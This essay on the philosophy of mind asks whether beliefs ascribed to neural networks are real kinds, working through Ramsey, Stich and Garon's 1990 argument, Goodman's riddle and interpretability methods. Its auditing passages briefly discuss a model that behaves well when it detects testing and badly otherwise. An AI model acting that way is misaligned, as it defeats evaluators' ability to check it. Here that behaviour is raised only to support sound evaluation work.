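# Do belief ascriptions to neural networks pick out real psychological kinds?

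## Belief, natural kinds and how neural networks store information

A belief ascription is a statement that a person, animal or machine believes something. People constantly make such statements about one another, and researchers now make them about artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models. The behaviour of these networks comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training and hardly at all from rules written by programmers. Around 1990, when networks were tiny, philosophers were already arguing about whether belief ascriptions describe anything real inside a network. The question now matters in practice because the people who check language models for dangerous behaviour use the word "believes" in their findings.

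Suppose an auditor tests a model on a series of tasks, sees it behave with unusual care, and reports that it "believes it is being tested". She may mean only that we can predict its behaviour better if we treat it as if it took the situation for a test. She may mean that something inside the network represents the situation as a test and helps produce the careful behaviour. Or she may be grouping the model with others that believe they are being tested, and implying that what she learns about some of them, such as which changes remove the caution, will hold for the rest.

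A belief ascription can predict a system's behavior well and still misdescribe its inner states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives an example, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, of a chess program that almost always brings its queen out early, although its code contains no instruction to do so and nothing from which that instruction quickly follows. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" predicts the program's play very well but is false as a report of something stored in the program. An auditor could also correctly identify inner states in two models but wrongly treat them as the same kind of state. She might find a state in each model that produces caution, yet be unable to learn anything about one model by studying the other, because the two states share only their effect on the output.

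Philosophers disagree about how much of this someone commits to by using the word "believes". Some hold that a system has a belief if its behaviour fits the right pattern, whatever goes on inside it, while others require an internal representation. On either view, the auditor's evidence has to match what she means by the word. Transcripts of one model can support a prediction, but she would need to do much more work to support a claim about a class of models.

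### The vocabulary of belief

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition, and philosophers write *p* for any proposition. A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition, such as believing, hoping or doubting that *p*. The attitude and the proposition can vary independently, so an auditor who finds that a model's internals represent the proposition "this is a test" has found a content but not yet an attitude. The model might be representing it as something the user claims, or as a supposition in a story.

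*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) describes belief as the attitude of regarding something as true, and says that what commonly unifies beliefs is their role in producing action. For example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in the fridge. The everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and similar states is called folk psychology. It works well and people rely on it daily, but that does not prove that beliefs exist. Chemists once explained combustion by phlogiston, a substance that burning supposedly released, but phlogiston does not exist. Eliminativism is the view that beliefs and the other propositional attitudes will also turn out not to exist.

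Auditors also write that a model "knows" or "suspects" something. On the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief, so doubts about whether a network can believe anything usually extend to whether it can know anything. Suspicion involves a degree of confidence, which many theorists measure on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). High confidence does not automatically amount to belief, however. Someone who holds one ticket in a large fair lottery may assign a probability of 0.9999 to losing and still regard the outcome as open.

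Most of what anyone believes is not on their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. His belief is occurrent on the rare occasions when he is thinking it, and standing the rest of the time. A common picture compares the mind to a warehouse, where a standing belief is an item in storage and an occurrent belief is the same item taken out for use. This picture has trouble with beliefs that nobody ever stored. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and it is hard to believe that each of these is stored separately. Philosophers usually call such beliefs tacit and explain them as things a person could quickly derive from what she has stored. "Quickly" is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp boundary between what someone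 tacitly believes and what she could merely work out.

### Natural kinds and projectable predicates

To say that the believers of *p* form a natural kind is to compare them with samples of zinc, which belong together for reasons that have nothing to do with human interests. Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar do not belong together in this way. Classes like "round and green things", an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on natural kinds, fall between these extremes. Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls are all round and green but share nothing else, so knowing that something belongs to the class tells you only that it is round and green.

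Some everyday words seem to name one kind of thing but cover more than one. "Jade", for example, refers to two different minerals, so a geologist who measured samples of only one and reported the result as true of jade in general could be wrong about the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives two fairly modest conditions for a natural kind. Its members should have some natural properties in common, and it should support inductive inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Some philosophers add stricter conditions, including sharp boundaries. Chemical elements have sharp boundaries, since no atom falls between chlorine, with seventeen protons, and argon, with eighteen. Human belief does not, because a small child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" comes to believe it gradually, with no moment at which the belief begins. The philosopher Richard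 Boyd offers a fairer standard, modelled on biological species. He treats a kind as a cluster of properties that regularly occur together because of some underlying mechanism, and an individual member may lack some of them.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word to show that the requirement of inductive inference is harder to state than it looks. The teaching notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* set out his argument with a thousand emeralds. All of them are green, so we conclude that all emeralds are green. A thing is "grue" if someone has observed it before now and it is green, or if nobody has observed it before now and it is blue. The thousand emeralds are therefore also grue. By the same form of reasoning, we should conclude that all emeralds are grue, and so that the next one we dig up will be blue.

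Nobody accepts that conclusion, even though both conclusions rest on the same evidence and the same logical form of inference. The difference must lie in the predicates. "Green" is projectable, meaning that observed cases of it give us reason to expect it in new cases, while "grue" is not. Goodman's explanation was that people have used "green" successfully in many past predictions and have never used "grue". W. V. Quine, who took up the puzzle in the 1960s, appealed to similarity instead, since two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds of which one is green and the other blue. Neither answer has ended the debate. Even without an agreed explanation, the contrast shows that a perfect record over the cases examined so far does not by itself justify a prediction about the next.

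The believers of *p* are a kind only if they share something beyond the evidence that led people to call them believers of *p*, and what they share is cohesive enough for findings about some of them to generalise to others. It need not be a physical structure, since different physical systems may perform the same psychological function (philosophers call this multiple realisation).

A weaker possibility is that "believes that *p*" might be projectable without marking out a natural kind, like "positively charged". Positively charged objects repel one another, and we can project that to new cases, although an up quark, a charged water droplet and a balloon rubbed on a jumper hardly seem to make up one kind of thing. An auditor could accept this, because she only needs her findings to carry over to new cases.

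### How a neural network stores information

A neural network consists of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and each unit has a bias, a number that makes it easier or harder to switch on. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. With incoming values *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and bias *b*, the unit's output, called its activation, is *f*(*w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*). Activations last only while the network processes an input, but the weights and biases stay the same across inputs unless someone trains the network further.

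Training begins with weights that are more or less random. A training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, calculates for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the example is a piece of text and the right output is whatever comes next. Sentences saying that Paris is the capital of France occur in the training text, and the weights shift until the network continues them correctly, without anyone entering the fact at a particular memory address.

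In a localist network, each item has its own unit. One unit stands for "copper conducts electricity" and another for "wood conducts electricity", so the network stores the fact about copper in an identifiable place. In a distributed representation, each item involves many units or weights, each of which serves many items. A toy network with four input units and one output unit can show the difference. Each sentence sets the four inputs to a pattern of +1s and −1s, and a positive output means "true" while a negative one means "false".

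| Sentence | Input pattern | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Copper conducts electricity | +1, +1, +1, +1 | true |
| Wood conducts electricity | +1, −1, +1, −1 | false |
| Silver conducts electricity | +1, +1, −1, −1 | true |
| Gold conducts electricity | +1, −1, −1, +1 | true |

Start with all four weights at zero and no bias. For every true sentence add a quarter of its pattern to the weights, and for every false one subtract a quarter. After the sentences about copper, wood and silver the weights are 0.25, 0.75, −0.25 and 0.25, and the network gives the right verdict on each; for silver the sum is 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 1. Now teach it about gold. The weights become 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. All four have moved, and the verdicts on copper, wood and silver are the same as before. There is no answer to the question of which weight holds the fact about gold, because all of them do, and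 all of them hold the other three facts as well. (The arithmetic is this tidy only because the patterns are at right angles to one another. With patterns that overlap, teaching a network one thing tends to disturb others.)

In a localist version, gold would have had its own unit and only one weight would have changed. In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that no part of a distributed network corresponds to a single belief, and that the networks that believe that *p* do not form a natural kind. Other philosophers have suggested that networks like these do contain representations, but not sentence-like ones.

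As a first approximation, it is reasonable to match standing beliefs with weights and occurrent beliefs with activations. Whatever a language model retains about Paris between conversations must be in its weights, while a belief that this particular conversation is a test can exist only in the activations that the conversation produces. But this match does not fit the warehouse picture. When the toy network processes the sentence about gold, it retrieves no stored item about gold, but computes its verdict from a pattern and four weights that it also uses for copper, silver and wood.

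Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so each position carries a running total, called the residual stream, through the stack. Within a layer, attention heads first move information between positions. For each token, a head calculates how much to take from each earlier position and adds information in those proportions. Information about a name at the start of a paragraph can reach a pronoun at the end this way. A block of ordinary units like those described above then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible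 next token.

### What interpreters and auditors look for

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network between input and output. Many of its methods start from the residual stream at a given layer and token, which in a large model is a vector of several thousand numbers. A researcher can train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict a property of the input from these vectors, such as whether a sentence is true. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry the information, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, the researcher needs an intervention, which means changing the activations or weights and checking whether the output changes as it should.

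An audit has the wider aim of finding out what a trained model knows, what it aims at and what it conceals, and it may combine conversations, behavioural tests and work on the internals. The auditor usually cares less about the tests than about what the model will do after them, when thousands of people are using it and nobody is checking. Goodman's puzzle applies here, because a record of good behaviour under test fits the hypothesis that the model behaves well and equally fits the hypothesis that it behaves well when examined and badly otherwise. We can dismiss the second kind of hypothesis for emeralds, since a stone's colour does not depend on whether anyone has looked at it. But a model's behaviour can depend on signs that someone is looking, and an auditor who says that a model "believes it is being tested" suspects that its behaviour depends on such signs.

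## The 1990 argument against beliefs in distributed networks

The argument grew out of a dispute over how to model the human mind. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, defended connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with networks of simple units. He proposed that the numbers in such a network correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary in the same issue, Stephen Stich argued that this had more radical consequences than Smolensky allowed. He compared the symbols of older psychological theories to caloric, the fluid that Lavoisier took to be the cause of heat. Caloric theory gave increasingly accurate predictions for many years, but physicists eventually replaced it with the theory that heat is molecular motion. Because nothing in the new theory was much like a fluid, they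 concluded that caloric does not exist, rather than that it had been molecular motion all along.

Stich's example was a person who believes that the hippie touched the debutante and then changes her mind. A symbolic model handles this by adding a negation sign to a stored sentence. A network that answers yes to "Did the hippie touch the debutante?" must be retrained to answer no, and retraining shifts weights throughout the network. In general, no stable cluster of elements stands for the proposition both before and after retraining.

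In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) applied that commentary's reasoning about scientific theories of the mind to belief itself. They argued that if networks of a certain kind are the right models of human belief and memory, then beliefs and the other propositional attitudes do not exist. They thought it was too early to tell whether such networks are the right models. They also expected some readers to find it absurd to deny that people have beliefs, and to conclude instead that the networks are wrong.

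### Propositional modularity

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that folk psychology treats beliefs as "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing other attitudes and behaviour. They call this cluster of claims propositional modularity.

Beliefs are functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose one at a time. Suppose Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but has forgotten nothing else. The story may be unlikely, but it is coherent. Ramsey and colleagues allow that nobody could have this belief without a good deal of background about cars, keys and refrigerators. They also allow that learning where the keys are may bring other beliefs with it, such as that the keys are not in the ignition. But it may not, since a person can believe for a long time that the keys are in the refrigerator and still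 go on searching the bedroom.

Beliefs are semantically interpretable, meaning that each has a content, and people use these contents to generalise about one another. For example, someone who believes that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and then learns that there is snow there, will typically conclude that the train will be late. This generalisation is meant to hold for anyone with those beliefs, so folk psychology treats "believes that the train will be late" as a projectable predicate.

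The causal claim requires a fact about which mental state was active on a given occasion and which was idle. Suppose Alice went to her office, where she wanted to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant, and either desire could have sent her there. Folk psychology allows that only the second one did, and that the first would have if the second had been missing. Ramsey and colleagues make the same point about beliefs with the case of a detective who could have reached his conclusion by two routes.

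Critics have mostly attacked the claim that folk psychology has these commitments. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, denied that connectionism would show folk psychology to be false. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, granted that the argument fails from the outset if folk psychology includes no claims about what goes on inside a believer. He added that philosophers, himself included, had been wrong to make claims about what ordinary people assume without empirical evidence.

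Before connectionism, most psychological models of memory fitted propositional modularity comfortably. In a semantic network, a model developed by the psychologists Collins and Quillian, each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. (A semantic network is a diagram of labelled facts and has little in common with a trained neural network.) A modeller can delete the node for one proposition without changing anything else. She can also say which nodes a search of memory passed through, and a search may well end without reaching the node for "cats have paws". She can test the model with generalisations such as "people who hear that the policeman arrested the hippie will, with a certain probability, remember that the policeman arrested the hippie". Such a generalisation treats everyone who remembers the arrest as belonging to one psychological kind.

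### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues aim their argument only at networks that meet three conditions. First, the weights and biases must encode information in a widely distributed way. Second, the individual hidden units, which lie between input and output, must not be easy to interpret as symbols for anything, such as "dog" or "fur". Following Smolensky, Ramsey and colleagues call this kind of coding subsymbolic. Third, the network's proposers must intend it as a model of thinking itself that competes with models like the semantic network. If they meant it only as an account of how the brain implements a semantic network, the argument would not threaten beliefs, just as discovering that a computer runs on voltages does not show that there are no sentences in its word processor.

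To show what such a network looks like, they built one. Network A has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and it classifies simple sentences about dogs, cats and fish as true or false. The input for "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111, where each digit turns one input unit on or off. The first eight digits stand for dogs and the last eight for fur. The code for cats is 11001100, and the code for fish is 11110000. The table gives each feature's code and the truth values the network was trained to output, with a dash for each sentence that was not in the training set.

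| Feature | Code | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | true | true | – |
| paws | 00110011 | true | true | – |
| fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| legs | 00111100 | true | – | false |
| scales | 00110000 | false | – | true |
| fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | – | false | true |
| eggs (Network B only) | 11001000 | – | – | true |

The network has 73 adjustable numbers: 64 weights from the input units to the hidden units, four weights from the hidden units to the output unit, and a bias on each of the four hidden units and the output unit. The experimenters trained the network by back-propagation, the standard method, until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

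The network needed hidden units. In a network without them, such as the toy network about copper and gold, each half of the sentence would add a fixed amount to the total: *d* for dogs, *f* for fish, *l* for legs and *s* for scales, along with a bias *b*. A positive total would mean "true". "Dogs have legs" and "Fish have scales" are true, so *d* + *l* + *b* and *f* + *s* + *b* must both be positive, and so must their sum, *d* + *f* + *l* + *s* + 2*b*. But "Dogs have scales" and "Fish have legs" are false, so *d* + *s* + *b* and *f* + *l* + *b* must both be negative, and so must their sum, which is also *d* + *f* + *l* + *s* + 2*b*. No choice of weights can make that sum both positive and negative.

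When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", eight input units are on. Its output depends on 41 numbers (the 32 weights leading from those units, the four weights to the output unit and the five biases), all of which also affect its output for other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues consider this the decisive difference from a semantic network. They find no distinct part of Network A that represents the proposition that dogs have fur, and conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in the computation.

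They also tested the trained network on two sentences that were not in its training set. It correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. They reported this to answer critics who said that such networks cannot generalise, but the input codes made the task easy. Every feature that belongs to dogs or cats has at least four 1s in its code, and every feature in Network A's training set that belongs to fish has two. A network that had learned only to count these 1s and check whether the animal was a fish would get all sixteen training sentences and both new ones right. The results do not show whether Network A learned this rule or something messier. If it did learn the rule, its outputs resemble the tacit belief that there are fewer than nine planets more than they resemble sixteen separately stored items.

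Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way, on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, adding this proposition would have meant adding one node. But Networks A and B differed in many places, and the differences did not correspond systematically to the added proposition. Ramsey and colleagues wrote that it is "quite senseless" to ask which part of Network B encodes it.

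That goes too far for "Fish have eggs". "Eggs" is the only feature whose code turns on the ninth input unit. The unit is at zero for the other sixteen sentences, so its four weights have no effect on them. An experimenter could therefore take Network A and change only those four weights until "Fish have eggs" produced exactly the same hidden activations as "Fish have fins". The network would then classify "Fish have eggs" as true, and its outputs for the other sixteen sentences would not change. She could remove the new information in the same way, by matching the activations for a false sentence such as "Fish have legs". Either change would meet the requirement in Henry's case that a belief be gained or lost on its own.

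The trick works only because the code happened to give the sentence about eggs an input unit that no other sentence uses, and none of the original sixteen sentences has such a unit. The four weights are not themselves the belief either, since the network's output on eggs also depends on weights that it uses for every other sentence. But the example shows that functional discreteness can refer to two different properties, which are easy to confuse. It may be possible to change one belief without changing any others even if that belief is not stored in a single place.

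### Two conclusions

Ramsey and colleagues draw two conclusions from these networks. The first is that no part or state of Network A is the belief that dogs have fur. The second is that the networks that store this information do not form a kind in connectionist psychology, although folk psychology treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a kind. Networks A and B both store the information, and so would a network trained on a few more or a few fewer sentences. There are indefinitely many such networks, and according to Ramsey and colleagues they have no projectable features in common that connectionist theory can describe. From a connectionist's point of view, they are "a chaotically disjunctive set" of arrangements of numbers.

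Neither conclusion follows from the other. Two networks might each store "Dogs have fur" in one removable place, but in formats so different that the networks with this belief would not form a kind. Or the networks might all share some measurable property of their overall organisation, even if none had a separate part for that belief. An auditor who finds a belief-like state in one model has therefore answered only the first half of the argument.

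The evidence for the conclusion about the class is also thinner. Because training starts from random weights, even two networks trained on identical sentences will usually end up with different weights, whether or not they have something in common at a more abstract level. Ramsey and colleagues report no systematic search for such a common property.

A clash with folk psychology does not yet show that beliefs do not exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody thinks Copernicus showed that there are none. Ramsey and colleagues admit that philosophers have no general rule for deciding when a new theory shows that something does not exist, as with caloric, and when it only corrects mistakes about it, as with the planets. They say it is bound to be a judgement call whether the new theory contains anything similar enough to the old entity to count as the same thing. The philosopher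 William Lycan required much less similarity. He expected "belief" to turn out to refer to some information-bearing inner state, even if that state had few of the properties common sense gives it. Ramsey and colleagues objected that on this view phlogiston exists too, because it is oxygen and earlier chemists were just wrong about the details.

A year later, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich called this reply to Lycan a mistake. He now thought that when a theory is seriously wrong, there is often no fact about whether its terms refer to anything, so "beliefs do not exist" may be neither true nor false. This matters less to an auditor than to a philosopher, because the auditor needs to know whether her model contains a separable state and whether other models share it, and Stich's change of mind affects neither question.

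### Hidden codes, activation patterns and dispositions

Several critics suggested that Network A contains discrete beliefs and that Ramsey and colleagues had overlooked them. A word processor, for example, may scatter a sentence across many memory addresses. Nobody could easily locate the sentence by looking at those addresses, but someone who knew the system could erase it and leave every other sentence intact. A trained network might have a similar discrete code that nobody has noticed.

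Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might contain a hidden code for individual beliefs, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought critics had to show that such a code was likely, not merely possible. That was reasonable in 1990, but it makes the argument depend on a factual claim about trained networks. Interpretability researchers now spend much of their time looking for hidden codes, and they could find one.

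Others, including Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, proposed that the code was in the activations of the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each sentence has its own point, so perhaps that point is the belief. The reply was that beliefs last. Most people who believe that kangaroos are marsupials have believed it for years and hardly ever think about it. But Network A has only one activation pattern at a time, and only while it is processing the relevant input.

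This is a good reason not to identify standing beliefs with activation patterns, but the patterns could still be occurrent beliefs, such as a model's belief that the present conversation is a test. Even then, having a pattern for *p* cannot be the same as believing that *p*, because Network A also has a pattern for "Cats have gills", which it classifies as false. Some feature of the pattern would have to distinguish the sentences the network classifies as true from those it classifies as false.

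Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something like a third option, that a standing belief is a disposition to produce the right pattern. A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even when there is no water, and Network A is disposed to respond to "Dogs have fur" in a certain way even while it is processing something else. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that such dispositions endure but denied that they are discrete, because the same weights and biases underlie all of them. When the network responds to *p*, it is hard to see what it could mean for its disposition to respond to *q* to have helped and its disposition to respond to *r* not to have. This reply depends on the claim that, in folk psychology, beliefs must be separately active or idle, so a philosopher who rejects that claim can still identify beliefs with dispositions.

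Some critics denied that networks like A could be serious models of memory. Daniel Dennett, among others, doubted that they could be scaled up from fifteen or twenty propositions to thousands. Language models have since made that doubt look misplaced, although their success does not show that human memory works in the same way. Critics also pointed out that Henry will remember where the keys are after being told once, while a network needs extensive retraining. Ramsey and colleagues had answers to some of these complaints but did not think they needed them. Their thesis was a conditional about what follows if such networks are good models of people, and a conditional with a false antecedent is true.

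### When the network is the candidate believer

An auditor wants to know whether a language model itself believes something, not whether it is a good model of human memory. So it no longer matters whether brains learn by back-propagation or whether people can learn facts one at a time. If the argument succeeds, it shows that the language model has no beliefs of the kind folk psychology describes, but it doesn't challenge the view that people have them. Pointing out that people obviously have beliefs doesn't answer the argument either, because that is a reason to reject a theory of people that leaves beliefs out, not a reason to think that a language model has any. Someone who is confident that the model does have beliefs could still conclude that propositional modularity is too strict a requirement for belief.

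The condition about intended cognitive models also needs replacing, since it concerns what modellers have in mind. It was meant to exclude networks that merely implement some system with discrete beliefs. When we ask whether the network itself has beliefs, the question is whether it implements such a system, whatever its builders intended. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) notes that those who see inference as a rule-governed step between thoughts will regard a network as one way of realising symbol manipulation. It contrasts this with association, where a state for Paris activates a state for France directly through an existing link, without a rule. Either process could make a model answer "France", but only rule-governed steps would give it anything like the inferences in Ramsey and colleagues' examples.

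It also matters which system the auditor means. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a language model in the strict sense is only a function from a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next one. It does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system, such as a chatbot. He is willing to say that the bare model encodes knowledge, but thinks it misleading to ascribe beliefs to something completely passive.

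Some larger systems satisfy propositional modularity much more easily than the networks inside them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which combine a language model with a memory of sentences in plain English. These sentences have contents, and each one directly affects what the agent does. If the sentence saying where the car keys are is deleted, the agent forgets that fact and nothing else, provided the network has not also learned it elsewhere. So an agent could have discrete states even if the network that reads them has none. But a stored sentence supplies only the content of a belief, and whatever makes the agent take it as true would be inside the network.

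### Recurrent networks and transformers

Network A is a feed-forward network, so the signal passes once from input to output and the network keeps no trace of it when processing the next sentence. Subotić (2021), in *Zdravorazumska psihologija, eliminativizam i sadašnjost konekcionizma* ("Folk psychology, eliminativism and connectionism today"), applied the argument to recurrent networks, which have a memory of earlier inputs. A simple recurrent network copies its hidden activations into extra units and feeds them back in with the next input. Such networks are hard to train on long sequences because the error signal tends to vanish or explode as it travels back through the sequence. Long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, address this by adding memory cells and gates that control what each cell takes in, passes on and discards.

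Subotić describes two systems that use LSTMs. One produces replies in dialogues about finding a restaurant or hotel and buying a laptop or television. The other classifies people's mental states from recordings of the brain's electrical activity, with a reported accuracy of 97.5%. The accounts of how these systems work don't mention beliefs or desires, and she concludes that connectionist cognitive science doesn't need them, though historians and others may keep them as a useful way of talking. The two systems are weak evidence for her conclusion. A program that sorts brain recordings was unlikely to have beliefs in the first place, and engineers may leave beliefs out of a description because they had no reason to look for any.

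The memory cell is more relevant to what Ramsey and colleagues said about activation patterns. In Network A, a pattern disappears with its input, but an LSTM can hold a value in a cell over many steps. A transformer keeps results computed from earlier tokens available for the rest of a conversation. A model that reads in the first line that the keys are in the refrigerator can use that information much later without any change to its weights. So activations can support something that outlasts a single input, although nothing like a belief someone has held for years.

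Distributed coding is the condition set by Ramsey and colleagues that a present-day transformer most clearly meets, at least on the surface. Nobody assigns each fact a place in the network, though training might still produce a hidden code of the kind they conceded was possible.

Opinion on whether transformers are subsymbolic has been shifting. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) describes language models as subsymbolic systems that process continuous vectors rather than discrete propositional units. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) places deep networks among the systems that do away with symbols. But *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports implicit symbolic structure in the representations of many kinds of model trained on different tasks. Because this structure is only approximate, the paper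 concludes that networks neither dispense with symbols nor strictly implement a symbol system. Also, the condition set by Ramsey and colleagues concerned single units and small groups of units. A transformer could meet it and still have directions, spread across thousands of units, that a probe can read.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) defends an older objection to connectionism. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". This follows by default in symbolic systems, because they build both sentences from the same parts, but connectionist models neither predict nor explain it. If that is right, networks still lack something that symbolic systems have. But even a network with perfect symbolic structure would not by itself refute Ramsey and colleagues. Network A's input codes already have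 separate parts for the animal and the feature, but its record of which combinations are true is still spread over the weights. To answer their argument, a critic would have to find separable structure in that record.

Researchers disagree about whether transformers are models of human thinking. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes a range of positions on what they can tell linguists. Insulationists see them as devices for generating probabilistic predictions and stress how far they are from human linguistic competence. Steven Piantadosi, by contrast, regards their achievements as a challenge to core assumptions of the tradition Noam Chomsky founded. The original conclusion about human beliefs depends on whether transformers are models of human thinking, but an auditor can leave that question open because she is asking about the transformer itself.

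## What a system must be like to have a belief

Ramsey, Stich and Garon looked for a part of Network A that was the belief that dogs have fur, and found none. Concluding that the network lacks this belief requires assuming that a belief must be a separate inner state. Many philosophers reject that assumption, and their alternative requirements determine what an auditor would have to find before she could say that a network believes something.

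Suppose a shop uses a language model to plan its deliveries. Early in a conversation, the manager types that the bridge is closed. The model then routes drivers along the ring road, and when a driver asks about the bridge, it answers that the bridge is closed. Whether the model believes this depends partly on facts about the model and partly on what a belief is.

### Belief as an inner representation

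Representationalists hold that a belief that *p* is an inner state that has *p* as its content and functions as a belief. *AI Wellbeing* quotes Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that most philosophers of mind probably accept some version of this view. Jerry Fodor, the best-known representationalist, required that these states be capable of being true or false, that they have causal powers, and that the generalisations of folk psychology be largely true of them. For example, if a model represents that the bridge is closed and that the ring road is the only other way into town, it should tend to conclude that drivers need the ring road.

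Fodor also thought that these states are sentences in an internal code, the language of thought. Such a code would contain the separate states that Ramsey and colleagues were looking for. But being a sentence is not one of Fodor's three conditions, and a pattern spread over thousands of units could in principle meet all three.

A belief must be able to be false, which makes it hard to show that a state has a particular content. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate the difficulty with a frog whose neurons respond to flies and occasionally to bees. If a state represents whatever causes it, the frog's state means "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. The usual reply is that a state represents what evolution or learning gave it the function of detecting. In a neural network, training would supply that function.

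Millière and Buckner describe how a researcher could test for a mistaken representation. Suppose a model is given a sentence with a singular subject and wrongly produces a plural verb, and a probe indicates that the activations encode "plural". If the researcher shifts them towards "singular", changing nothing else, and the model then produces the correct verb, she has some evidence that the model misrepresented the subject and that this caused the mistake. To show that the delivery model has a belief about the bridge, she would need a similar result for its routes and would have to rule out that the state only records what the manager said.

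Martin Davies thought that belief requires still more inner structure. Someone who knows that Oscar is a bachelor can infer that Oscar is unmarried, and can make the same inference about Elmer. Davies argued that a single inner mechanism must underlie both inferences, since both draw on the same grasp of what a bachelor is. Distributed networks seem to fail this test. Smolensky had conceded that the parts standing for coffee in the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar are similar but not identical. Frances Egan replied, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, that folk psychology includes very few assumptions about concepts. It doesn't even rule out that grasping a concept involves contact with abstract Platonic objects. Even if Egan is right, Davies's condition matters in practice to an auditor, because if a model represents the bridge differently in different contexts,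 a probe that works in one may fail in another.

On the representationalist account, all believers of *p* have a state with the same content and the same role. That could make them a psychological kind. But two models could still encode *p* differently, so an auditor could not assume that the same probe or intervention would work on both.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Daniel Dennett wrote that a system "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called this way of treating a system the intentional stance, and philosophers call the general view interpretationism. To keep thermometers from counting as believers, Dennett added that we must be able to explain the system better this way than by treating it as a physical object or an artefact.

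In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Dennett explained how beliefs could be real without being items inside the head. He proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing them one by one. For example, a record of ten thousand delivery routes is much shorter if we can write "avoids the bridge" and list the exceptions. The pattern exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. Two interpreters might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and Dennett accepted that there may then be no further fact about which interpreter has identified the real beliefs.

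On this view, as Stich acknowledged, the 1990 argument fails at the outset. The evidence for a belief is behaviour, and a lot of it is needed because beliefs and desires explain behaviour only in combination. A model that keeps sending drivers by the ring road may believe the bridge is closed and want them to arrive, or it may equally believe the bridge is open and want to avoid the toll. An auditor could distinguish these hypotheses by telling the model that the toll no longer applies and seeing whether its directions change. She could also look inside the model, but only to predict what it would do in situations she has not tried.

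Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a database of all possible exchanges. Interpretationists must either call this machine a believer or add a condition about how a believer's behaviour is produced. Language models are not literally machines of this sort. Millière and Buckner note that models memorise some of their training text, but their capacity to do so is limited and they also produce text that the training data did not contain.

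If Dennett is right, systems that believe *p* share a pattern of behavior and need not have anything else in common. "Believes that the bridge is closed" could still be projectable, since it would support predictions about routes the system hasn't planned yet. But if an auditor found a way to remove the belief from one model, the account would give her no reason to expect the same method to work on another.

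### Belief as a set of dispositions

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a set of tendencies. For Robert Stalnaker, to believe *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if *p* and your other beliefs were true. This is close to Dennett's view but does not involve an interpreter. Schwitzgebel also includes dispositions to think and feel in certain ways. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed is disposed to say so and to avoid the bridge, but also to draw conclusions from that belief and to feel surprised at seeing a van drive across.

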